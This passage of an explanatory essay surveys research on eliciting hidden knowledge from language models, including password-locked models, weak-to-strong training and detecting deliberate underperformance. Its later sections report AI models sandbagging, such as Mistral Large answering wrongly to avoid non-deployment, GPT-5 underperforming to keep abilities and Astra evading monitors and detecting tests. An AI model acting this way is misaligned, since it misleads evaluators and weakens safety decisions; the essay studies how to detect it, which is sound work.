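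Poor demonstrations limited the result, however many there were. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a fairly weak model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often did much worse than they could with the password. Good demonstrations also didn't work as well when the model couldn't imitate them closely. Training on reference explanations of bugs left a large gap, which nearly closed when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked one had learned to copy. So it may be better for a specialist to correct the model's own best answers than to write new ones in a very different style.

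Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can write a good answer but someone can recognise one. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and bug explanation when the weak answers were good enough to start from. It did worse in mathematics, where the weak answers were so poor that the model rarely produced a correct one to learn from. The same limit applies to expert-level answers. A model that gives one 2% of the time will produce about 13 in 640 attempts, but if it gives only one in 10,000 attempts, most rounds will have no expert-level answer to reward.

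A password lock added by fine-tuning may be easier to undo than a habit from pretraining. To check, the researchers trained tiny models on a made-up task, with the lock in place from the start. These models needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the number was still small.

The larger doubt is that the hidden ability was probably easy to bring back, because Greenblatt and colleagues trained their main models to use it with the password at the same time as they trained them to hide it without the password. They warn that good answers may be less prominent in ordinary models, so their results are weaker evidence about innocent failures than about deliberate underperformance. A textbook-level default is usually an innocent failure, so the single demonstration is best read as showing what can happen under favourable conditions.

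In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) made password-locked models harder to unlock by adapting circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the internal activity behind an unwanted behaviour. On multiple-choice questions, prompting still brought out the hidden ability in both these models and ordinary password-locked ones, but steering the models' internal activity did not. When the circuit-broken models had to write code, only fine-tuning worked. Writing an explanation is more like writing code than answering a multiple-choice question, since the model has to produce the whole answer itself. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever an evaluator can do it, and their results suggest that combining methods also helps.

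### How little has to change

If fine-tuning mostly draws out what the model already knows, a very small change to the model should be enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) tested this by training only a few randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

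One hundred weights of 32 bits each can hold at most 400 bytes, or about 70 words of plain text. That is too little to store a course in aerodynamics, so most of what the model needed must have been in the model already. The argument is weaker for the 95% figure, because 10,000 weights could in principle hold 40,000 bytes, enough for a long essay. Some of the gap may also come from answer format rather than knowledge, because a model with only pretraining can fail a test by not answering in the expected form.

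*Neural Thickets* suggests why small changes to a model's weights can do so much. In large, well-pretrained models, many weight settings close to the pretrained ones are good at particular tasks. The researchers tried many random changes to the weights, kept the versions that scored best and combined their answers by vote. This simple method was competitive with standard reinforcement learning. It still needs a score to select by, so for expert-level answers somebody has to grade what each version produces.

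### Counting what the model learned

Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much a model learns in training. They start from surprise. If a model gives the correct answer a probability $p$, its surprise at seeing that answer is $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 2 bits for a probability of 25% and 1 bit for 50%. Excess description length, or EDL, adds up the model's surprise at each training example just before it trains on that example, then subtracts the surprise that would remain after training:

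$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the surprise at example $i$, $n$ is the number of examples, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average surprise on new questions. The result estimates how many bits of useful, general information the model learned.

In a made-up example, two models train on the same 1,000 four-option questions. Both start by guessing and end up giving the correct answer 87% probability, a surprise of 0.2 bits. One already had the ability and reaches that level after three examples, while the other improves gradually.

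| | Ability already there | Ability taught |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at the first three examples | 2, 1 and 0.5 bits | About 2 bits each |
| Surprise at the rest | 0.2 bits each | Falls steadily to 0.2 bits |
| Total over 1,000 examples | 202.9 bits | About 1,100 bits |
| Finished model on 1,000 new questions | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| EDL | 2.9 bits | About 900 bits |

The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the one that lacked the ability absorbed about 300 times as much information. With 100 examples, the model that already had the ability would have an EDL of 2.9 bits, or 0.029 bits per example, which falls to 0.0029 with 1,000 examples. The other model would have absorbed about 9 bits from 100 examples, or 0.09 bits per example, which rises to 0.9 with 1,000. Donoway and colleagues treat a steady fall in EDL per example as a sign of elicitation and an early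 rise as a sign of teaching.

A low EDL means little unless the score has also risen. Training on random answers gives an EDL near zero because there is nothing general to learn, and a model that learns nothing from good answers can also have a low EDL. EDL also depends on the training method, so an examiner has to use the same one when comparing models.

The best support comes from an experiment in which Donoway and colleagues taught models a skill, such as multiplication, before the main training. They report that this made a teaching task look like an elicitation task and cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example could often unlock a large part of a model's best performance, across tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions.

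Long explanations are harder to measure because most of their words reflect style. A model learning to write like an aerodynamicist will improve quickly at first, whether or not it learns any aerodynamics. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that give the answer. For the wing, the training examples could reuse the earlier choice between a true point and an expert-sounding false one, so that style can't affect the result.

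### Learning from a weaker teacher

All of this assumes that someone can supply good demonstrations. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues studied what happens when the only available supervisor knows less than the model. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes their design. Burns's team trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a large model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a second copy of the large model on correct answers to show the best result to expect. They measured how much of the gap between the small model's score and this ceiling the student closed, which is the recovered share with the small model's score as the starting point.

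The large model often did better than its supervisor, probably because the correct rule was easier for it to learn than the supervisor's scattered mistakes. In support of this, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that the large model recovered more when Burns and colleagues first gave it unsupervised training related to the task, which should make the relevant ideas more prominent.

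But a supervisor's errors can be systematic. Suppose a supervisor mislabels 20% of answers about wings. If the mistakes are random, the student has no simple rule to copy and may do better by learning the aerodynamics. But if the supervisor always accepts the Kutta condition for rounded edges, the student can learn that error as a rule.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make the difference exact for a simple kind of student, a linear one that learns the closest match to its labels that it can represent. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, $e_\parallel$, and a part that it can't, $e_\perp$. With squared errors, this gives

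$$\text{supervisor's error} = \|e_\parallel\|^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \|e_\parallel\|^2$$

where $A$ is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. Take $A = 2$ and a supervisor whose error of 5 consists of parts of size 4 and 1. If the student can't represent the larger part, its own error is 3, which is better than the supervisor's. If it can represent only the larger part, its error is 6. Li and Cai give an example with these same totals, in which the supervisors' errors look alike by the usual measures but the students' results differ.

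Language models aren't linear students, so the formula is only a guide, but it gives little reason to expect a model to avoid its supervisor's misconceptions. A large model can represent the equal-transit story very well because its training text contains many versions of it, so a supervisor who believes the story will probably pass it on. Li and Cai also prove that you can't always tell from unlabelled questions, however many you have, whether a student will improve on its supervisor. A limited number of correct labels can be enough to decide which supervisors to rely on, and that number doesn't depend on the student's complexity. This suggests using a specialist's time to label questions on which differently supervised copies of the model disagree.

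Later methods try to identify which of the supervisor's labels are reliable. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that models trained on a weak supervisor's labels still perform worse than models trained on correct answers, and that confidently wrong labels do the most damage when the new questions differ from the training questions. Its method uses the model's internal activity to estimate which labels to trust.

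In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The best method closed 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about \$18,000, and closed 97%. One of their methods, which reached 93%, used an unsupervised probe to find what the strong model seemed to represent as true, and gave little weight to the supervisor's labels that disagreed with the probe.

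The 97% probably overstates what a user could achieve. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and the scoring used correct labels, which nobody would have in a real case. The best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another worked only on mathematics. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with their company's full training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The main task also rewarded agreement with people's preferences, so a model could do well by choosing the textbook-level explanation.

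### Training on the model's own labels

Another approach does without a supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label statements as true or false and then trained it on the labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for the set of labels with the highest score

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labels}) \;-\; I$$

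The sum is high when the model can easily predict the label $y_i$ of each statement $x_i$ from the other statements and their labels. $I$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem that are both marked true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The search typically starts from eight random labels. It then picks a statement, gives it the label that best fits the others, repairs any contradictions and usually keeps the change only if the score rises.

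On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 90.9% after training on its own labels and 92.0% after training on the correct ones. With labels from GPT-4o, a stronger commercial model at the time, it scored 81.9%. Even with a carefully written prompt, the pretrained models often did no better than guessing on this and two other tests, so the training brought out knowledge that prompting had not. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with self-generated labels. On average, it matched a version trained on human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

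The TruthfulQA result is encouraging, though the model may have seen the answers in pretraining. A more general problem is that a wrong set of labels can be coherent. If someone marks every popular belief about wings as true and every correction as false, their labels are just as predictable as an aerodynamicist's. The method finds whichever consistent idea is most prominent in the model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect good results, but it treats the pretrained model as the best available guide to which patterns are plausible, and that guide may be wrong when a misconception is widespread.

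Wen, Ankner and colleagues demonstrated the limit themselves by inventing a rule that a poem is better if it mentions the sun. Their method did no better than chance because nothing in the model connected quality with the sun. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested cases where a different idea was more prominent than truth. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B political statements and asked which were factually correct, but most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning. They also mixed arithmetic with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would have been confident only about the arithmetic, and none managed this reliably. Disputed questions about rounded edges could cause similar trouble, since a true-or-false label requires treating one side as correct.

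Canavan and colleagues used a method that is related to internal coherence maximization but takes less compute, so they didn't test internal coherence maximization directly. Training on correct labels for much easier questions was also unreliable, and combining it with unsupervised methods only partly helped. Anyone who uses a model's own labels to bring out expert knowledge should have a specialist check some of them, especially where the popular answer and the expert answer differ.

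### Telling the model who is judging

In their August 2026 paper, Harris and colleagues keep the flawed feedback but add a label to each training prompt describing how good or how biased the judge is. After training, the user asks for an answer that would satisfy a better judge than any in the training data. For expert-level answers, the training labels might be "graded by a school pupil" and "graded by an undergraduate", and the user would ask for an answer "graded by specialists".

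They tried this on two small problems. In one, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on political writing that always leaned left or right, with the leaning labeled in the prompt, and then asked it for unbiased writing. Its responses were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% with randomly assigned labels. But the original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels had limited the damage from biased examples without bringing out anything new.

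The other problem is closer to elicitation. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights had to classify a user's answer to a one-digit addition as right or wrong, and the reward for agreeing with a wrong answer depended on how suggestible the judge was. The original model was right 52.6% of the time. Training without labels left it at 51.5%, while training with labels and then naming a strict judge raised it to 73.8%. That last figure averages six training runs that learned to use the label and three that failed.

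Some of the judges in training rewarded honest corrections more than agreement, so the model got useful feedback on the sums, and the labels showed it when that feedback applied. Nobody has tested whether a model trained with labels for pupils and undergraduates can then give an answer that specialists would accept. It might learn only that better judges like longer answers.

### Running the test

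An examiner who can fine-tune the model can combine the more reliable of these ideas. The examiner starts from the earlier test of 100 questions, where the invented model gave 40 expert-level answers by default and the best score known to be reachable was 76.

Specialists write or correct about 50 demonstrations on topics that none of the 100 questions covers. For a test on wings, the topics could be pipes, sails and spinning balls. Someone checks that no demonstration contains an essential point from the test's grading sheets, because an answer about sails that mentions the Kutta condition could teach that point to the model. As with examples in a prompt, some demonstrations should involve no important exception.

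The examiner trains three copies of the same model with identical settings:

- one on the expert demonstrations;
- one on textbook-level answers to the same questions, rewritten with the experts' vocabulary, length and confidence;
- one on the model's own default answers.

The copy trained on style shows how much of any gain comes from sounding like an expert. The copy trained on default answers is needed because Greenblatt and colleagues found that even training on weak answers slightly raised scores on two of their four tasks. Graders then mark all the answers without knowing which copy wrote them.

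Suppose the copy trained on default answers gives 41 expert-level answers, the style copy 46 and the expert copy 67. The expert copy recovered 27 of 36 points, or 75%, but the style copy recovered 17% without any expert content. The 21-point difference between them better measures what the experts' content added. If only the expert copy gave an expert-level answer on 27 questions, and only the style copy did on 6, the 95% interval for that difference is roughly 11 to 31 points.

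As a check, the examiner can include a few questions about findings published after the model's training data ends. The model can't know the answers, so its score on these questions should stay near zero. If the expert copy passes them, either the graders are rewarding style or the demonstrations have leaked information about the answers. The examiner can also train more copies on 1, 5 and 20 demonstrations to see how quickly the score rises.

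| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The expert copy improves on the held-out topics after a few demonstrations, and the style copy doesn't | The model already knew the missing points |
| Both copies improve equally | The graders reward style, or an expert manner was enough to bring out the knowledge |
| The expert copy improves only on new questions about the demonstrated topics | The training taught facts about those topics, or a habit too narrow to transfer |
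| The score keeps rising slowly as demonstrations are added | Teaching, or knowledge that is hard to bring out |
| The answers contain more conditions, but many are false | The model learned that experts add conditions without knowing which ones apply |
| Nothing improves | The knowledge is missing, or the training failed to reach it |

The examiner can separate the two explanations for equal improvement by testing the graders with planted answers, as before. If nothing improves, the examiner can train the model on the test topics themselves. This will show whether the method works at all, but not what the model knew beforehand. A model that deliberately resists training could also show no improvement. The next section covers a 2025 auditing game that tested how well evaluators can catch models that underperform on purpose.

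## When a model may be underperforming on purpose

Suppose a model still gives only 40 expert-level answers out of 100 after someone has tried several prompts. It may be simplifying by default or failing to recall what it has stored. It may also be sandbagging, which now usually means underperforming deliberately. "Deliberately" here means that the low score serves a purpose, though this doesn't have to involve a human kind of intention. The purpose may come from the developer or from the model's own reasoning about the consequences of a high score.

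The possibility of deliberate underperformance matters most to people who test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons, because companies and governments choose safeguards partly based on the test results. It also matters to anyone who wants expert answers, since a better prompt may not help if the model is holding back.

### Telling the causes apart

A single score can't separate the three causes, but some further checks can.

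| Check | Novice-level default | Failure of recall | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the specialist's answer | Often improves | Little change | Unpredictable |
| Give text that leads up to the answer | Often improves | Often improves | Unpredictable |
| Change only the consequences of a high score | No change | No change | The score may change |
| Compare a multiple-choice score with guessing | Rarely far below, unless the questions target misconceptions | Rarely far below | Sometimes far below |
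| Read the thinking | A simple explanation | Failed attempts to remember | Sometimes a stated reason to do badly |

Changing the stated consequences of a good or bad score is the most informative check, because it shouldn't affect what a model knows or how simply it explains things. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) used this check on Mistral Large in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. They told the model to do its best on school maths problems, but the files it had to open included a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. In the comparison version, the note said this would happen if it did badly. With the first note, the model solved 66.6% of 30 problems, and in its reasoning it cited the note as grounds for answering wrongly. Nobody had told it to underperform, though it may have read the note as a hint about what its developers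 wanted.

A score far below chance can also be a sign that a model is underperforming on purpose. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) trained a small model to answer wrongly when the prompt suggested an evaluation. The model got 85% of multiple-choice questions right without that cue and 4% with it, while guessing among four options would get about 25%. A model can be wrong that consistently only if it recognises the right answers. But a contest between two teams of researchers showed that the absence of such signs proves little.

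### The auditing game

In December 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on whether evaluators can catch a model that is deliberately underperforming. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were underperforming and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, hacking, difficult science questions and noughts and crosses.

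Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked. Cedar underperformed on many tasks and Oak only on hacking. The other three were honest, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to make them look suspicious. The blue team could compare each model with a small one they knew to be honest. To win, they had to estimate the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for both locked models and at 50% or less for every honest one.

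In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would average 2.5. They accused all three honest models of underperforming on purpose and concluded that only Cedar, which was in fact underperforming, was fit to deploy. In an easier trial game, where the red team made only a token effort to fool them, they had caught one of two underperforming models and accused no honest ones.

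Reading the models' answers didn't help, because Cedar's mistakes looked just like those of a weaker model. Honest models also looked suspicious. An AI agent that reviewed the answers took one honest model's score of almost exactly 50% as a sign of careful calibration. Another honest model was a copy of the trusted small one, made to look larger by adding layers that did nothing. The blue team thought it was 95% likely to be sandbagging, partly because they expected a larger model to do better.

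Prompting was unreliable too. The blue team tried worked examples and sixteen other instructions, including Bible verses. Some honest models improved more than Cedar, and different honest models responded to different prompts, so the trusted model was a poor guide to how much improvement was normal. But a prompt raised Oak's hacking score by 8 points, which helped the team reach its one correct verdict.

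Probes, which the blue team trained to separate honest from dishonest statements, did better. Their scores were higher on Cedar than on any other model across many tests. But the probes also reacted to double negatives and failed on Oak, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to change its verdict on Cedar.

In the second phase, the blue team could fine-tune the models. They trained four of the five, each time on a single correct answer that a stronger model had written to a question from one of the tests. This brought Cedar above the level it reached with its password. The team ran out of time before trying the method on Oak's hacking test, but when the researchers tried it later, Oak's score rose by 35 points. Training on a single demonstration therefore restored full performance in both locked models on every task where they had been holding back.

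Even so, the blue team finished with only two correct verdicts out of five. They now identified Cedar and cleared one honest model, but they dropped their correct accusation against Oak after training it on other tasks didn't change its hacking score. Training the models to stop refusing requests didn't reveal any hidden ability either.

### Why an improvement doesn't prove intent

The single demonstration also helped honest models. It raised one honest model's score on the science questions by 10 points, and the trusted small model's score on some of the reasoning questions by the same amount. At noughts and crosses, most models' scores rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the demonstration contained a winning sequence of moves. Oak gained 35 points from the demonstration but only 13 from its password, so the improvement overstated how much it had been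 withholding.

As an invented example, suppose 5% of models are sandbagging, and one demonstration clearly improves every sandbagging model and 20% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 sandbagging models and 190 honest ones would improve, so only 21% of the models that improved would have been sandbagging. Novice-level defaults are common, and the more often honest models answer below their ability, the weaker the evidence that a model that improved was underperforming on purpose.

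Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the tested task to remove any underperformance, whether or not anyone can show it was deliberate. This also suits someone who wants expert answers, because the fine-tuned copy performs better whatever caused the original to underperform. An investigator who needs to know about intent has to look for other evidence, such as a score that changes with the stakes.

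### Secrets that a model denies knowing

A model can also withhold a fact while using it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to do this. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and the third gave advice suited to the user's gender while denying that it knew the gender. A smaller model then tried to guess each secret using various elicitation methods.

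The best methods were writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting it continue, or having the model write the user's next message. With these, the smaller model guessed the instruction or the gender more than 90% of the time. They worked much worse on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that one word. Adding noise to the model's activity barely helped.

Reading the model's internal activity helped too, but less. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the information may not be active then. The internal methods were more useful on ordinary requests that depended on the secret. For the wing, this suggests reading the model's internal activity while it solves a problem about a rounded edge, rather than while it answers whether it knows the topic.

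These secrets were fairly simple, and Cywiński and colleagues note that a longer conversation might have uncovered them without any special method.

### Changing the model from inside

In 2024, Tice and colleagues proposed adding random noise to a model's weights. Noise should lower the scores of a model that is answering normally, but if a model is underperforming on purpose, noise may disrupt that behavior before it damages the model's ability. They divided the best score with noise by the score without it to get an improvement ratio. The ratio was 1.00 to 1.14 for models answering normally and 1.18 to 10.29 for models told to underperform.

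With noise, Mistral Large's score on the test with the discouraging note rose from 66.6% to 100%. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model with a two-thirds chance of solving each problem would solve all 30 about once in 200,000 tries, and the study's usual procedure used about 500 tries.

Noise has done worse in later tests. In the auditing game, the average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it wasn't, too small a difference to identify the sandbagging models. Le and colleagues found that noise recovered between 0% and 3% of the hidden ability in eleven password-locked models. Tice and colleagues had reported ratios of 3.1 and 5.0 for two such models, but the ratio can be large even when noise recovers little of the hidden ability. If noise raises a model's score from 2% to 10% when the model could score 50%, the ratio is 5, but noise has recovered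 only a sixth of the hidden ability.

Le and colleagues' own method, reference-grafting, makes a more precise change. They compare the model's activity $h$ when it answers honestly with its activity when it holds back, and find the direction $v$ along which the two differ. They then replace the model's position along that direction with its honest value $t^*$:

$$h \;\mapsto\; h - (h\cdot v)\,v + t^* v$$

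The rest of the activity stays the same. In one small model, the position was about −28 when the model was withholding and +68 when it was honest. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then jumped. Steering that stops short of this threshold has almost no effect, which may explain why Hofstätter and colleagues (see the section on fine-tuning) couldn't unlock such models that way.

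On multiple-choice questions, grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap in the eleven locked models, about as much as fine-tuning did. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction. A direction found with school science questions also brought out withheld knowledge of hazardous biology, so it seems to represent withholding in general rather than a particular subject.

But a direction taken from models told to underperform recovered about 0% in models trained to underperform. Grafting also failed on a circuit-broken model, with a result of −11%. On another circuit-broken model, it seemed to recover 89% when Le and colleagues scored only the choice of letter, but just 35% when they required coherent text, which an expert explanation needs.

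Grafting also requires examples of the model behaving honestly. Le and colleagues had these because they knew the password. When they built the honest reference without the password, as an outside evaluator would usually have to, recovery on hazardous knowledge fell from about 90% to about 28%.

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) studied attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Some heads form groups whose activity rises and falls together. When the researchers told four models to underperform, the connections within these groups became less dense, whichever of four methods they used to find the groups. Density fell by only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, but rewording an honest prompt changed it by no more than 0.24 points.

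They then trained small adjustments to the heads that had lost the most connections. The four models had scored between 17% and 47% on MMLU, and this raised their scores to between 64% and 77%. The gains ranged from 16 to 60 points. The next table shows accuracy for two password-locked models and two circuit-broken ones, all of which had learned in training to underperform.

| Method | Locked, base model | Locked, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
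|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Starting the model's reply | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Noise | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Adjusting selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

Adjusting the heads was clearly best for only one of the four models. Putting five examples in the prompt worked as well or better on both locked models, and starting the model's reply for it worked best on the circuit-broken base model. No method was reliable on every model, so an evaluator should try simple methods as well as elaborate ones. Niyigaba and colleagues also say they haven't established that the change in connections causes the underperformance.

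Fine-tuning did surprisingly badly on the locked models, given that one demonstration was enough in the auditing game. The choice of demonstrations may explain the difference. Taylor and colleagues took theirs from the test itself and kept the best-scoring stage of training, while Niyigaba and colleagues say they drew theirs from a separate set of general-knowledge questions.

Nearly all of these results come from models that researchers trained or told to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals, because that model might adapt to the evaluator's methods. But a model that has to reason about when to hold back could be easier to catch, since its thinking might show the plan, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

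### Reports on deployed models

Outside evaluators have seen released models underperform strategically in constructed tests. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing abilities that would help it reach a long-term goal. It showed deceptive tendencies less often than the earlier model o3, and the goals in its instructions strongly affected its behavior. The tests don't measure how often GPT-5 sandbags in ordinary use.

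Companies now report on deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, states that the company's monitoring found no instances of sandbagging. But it ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its thinking and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes the lack of detected cases less reassuring.

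OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more direct evidence that monitoring can fail. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations undetected. Its thinking was also less likely to contain incriminating information than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These results show what Astra can do when instructed; in OpenAI's other tests, it was better aligned overall than Sol.

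Those other tests also have a weakness. Astra often detects that it is being tested, and a model that behaves well in a test it has detected may behave differently elsewhere. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, Apollo Research tested Astra before its release and concluded that this problem made the test results much less useful.

A developer can also limit a model without telling the user. The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a commentary on the model released in June, reports that users got no notice when one of the model's safeguards restricted work on developing frontier AI. A user who got a weak answer about training a model could have mistaken the restriction for ignorance. Two days after the launch, the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model already described these safeguards as an initial version. Before concluding that a model is holding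 back, an evaluator should ask the developer which restrictions apply and, if possible, test a version without them.

### Does the best score set a limit?

Elicited performance is a lower bound on a model's ability, unless luck or teaching explains it. Safety decisions often need an upper bound, a score the model won't exceed once people are using it. Le and colleagues cite Che and colleagues, who argue that tests which change only the prompt give a lower bound, while changing a model's weights or internal activity gives a more cautious estimate of how much it could do.

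Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what has to be true before a fine-tuned model's score can serve as an upper bound:

- a model that holds back on the test tasks must also hold back on the training tasks;
- the training must penalise it for holding back;
- the training must remove the behaviour that it penalises.

We have good reasons to expect this to work in many cases. "Don't hold back" is a simple rule, so a model may learn it from few examples. Training has many chances to correct a model that underperforms on many tasks, and a model that underperforms on only a few may have suspiciously uneven results. Redwood Research also judged that models could barely reason about sandbagging, but the results for GPT-5 make that judgment hard to rely on now.

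Each of the three conditions can fail, however. The first failed for Oak, since training on other tasks didn't affect its hacking score. Redwood Research describes an evaluator who has ten dangerous tasks and puts five in the training set and five in the test set. If a model holds back on only one of the ten, there is an even chance that the task is in the test set and the model is never trained on it.

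The second condition fails if human graders can't recognise the model's best work, or if the demonstrations are worse than what the model could do. People may also demonstrate the wrong approach. On one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training an agent to copy the experts might make it perform worse.

The third condition can fail because good demonstrations are expensive and a few may not be enough. Redwood Research also considers whether a model could interfere with its own training, but treats this as speculative. A more ordinary problem is that a model may develop some abilities while working on a long task, where training can't easily reach them.

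Experiments with locked models can only partly test these conditions, because nobody knows what level of performance to aim for in an ordinary model. Redwood Research suggests allowing a safety margin above the elicited score and repeating the evaluation as methods improve.

The second condition is especially hard to meet for expert explanations. If graders reward the textbook-level account of lift, a model can leave out the dispute over rounded edges without lowering its score, and more training won't make the model include it. Taylor and colleagues tested only tasks with clear correct answers, so their success with one demonstration may not carry over to explanations. The invented model's reachable score of 76 is also a lower bound.

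## Judging expert answers without an answer key

Every method so far needs someone who can recognise an expert-level answer. An aerodynamicist can tell whether an explanation of lift leaves out something important, but most people who want that explanation can't, and they may prefer the account they learned at school. Even the scoring rubrics from earlier work only if specialists fill them in.

*Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, describes the general problem that developers train a model on the judgements of people who know less than it does. It notes that people can judge a human expert's trustworthiness partly from surface features such as tone and confidence, and asks whether similar signals exist for models. Tone is a doubtful signal for models, since a short role prompt can make almost any answer sound like an expert's.

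### Specialists who compare answers blind

Specialists can often say which of two answers is better even when nobody has written a key. In Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, sixteen contract law professors from 14 US law schools wrote the kind of questions students ask after class. The researchers picked 40 of them, covering cases and statutes, legal doctrine, hypothetical situations and policy. Each professor answered ten questions written by colleagues. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 40, as did NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the course textbook. The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, and chose the one they would rather give a student.

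The judges made 2,918 comparisons, some of them between the two models. On average, they preferred the models' answers to the professors' 75% of the time. Every judge preferred the models overall, and the lowest rate for any judge was 56%. Judges flagged an average of 3.5% of the models' answers and 12.1% of the professors' as harmful to learning, though the rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

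The professors had been told to spend no more than about three minutes on each answer and to avoid research if they could. Longer answers also tended to win. But the models won more often than length and other features of the wording predicted, so the content probably mattered too.

A more serious limit is that the judges were choosing an answer of about 90 words for a first-year student. A textbook-level answer is often the right one to give such a student, so a model could win by simplifying well. The result is good evidence that models can write introductory answers that specialists are happy to give students, but much weaker evidence that those answers are correct in every detail or that a specialist would rely on them.

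Salinas and colleagues argue that the judges shared a professional standard, because two professors who saw the same pair of answers agreed more often than their common preference for the models would explain. They agreed on about 77% of pairs for policy questions and 65% to 68% for the other kinds. But two people who each independently chose Gemini 76% of the time would agree on about 64% of pairs ($0.76^2 + 0.24^2$), and only the policy figure is well above that.

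To test for expert-level answers, an examiner could keep the blind design but ask, "Which answer would you rely on yourself, and does either contain an error or leave out something important?" The people writing the human answers should have time and sources. The same test can compare the model's default answer with its elicited answer, at similar lengths. If specialists prefer the elicited answer on 60 of 100 questions, the 95% interval runs from 50% to 69%, so a hundred questions is roughly the minimum for detecting a preference of that size. Collecting more judgements on the same questions helps less, and the law study's 2,918 comparisons cover only 40 questions.

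A model can take over some of the judging. Salinas and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick agreed with the majority of the professors as often as the most typical professor did, and they used it to rank newer models. This makes large comparisons practical, but it only carries over the professors' preferences, including any mistaken ones.

### Panels that vote on claims

Specialists can also vote on single claims. Since 2011, members of a standing panel of leading academic economists have rated their agreement with propositions on subjects such as trade and financial regulation. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) collected 45,983 responses from 179 economists to 885 propositions and put the same propositions to 15 models. The models answered on the same five-point scale, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and added a short reason.

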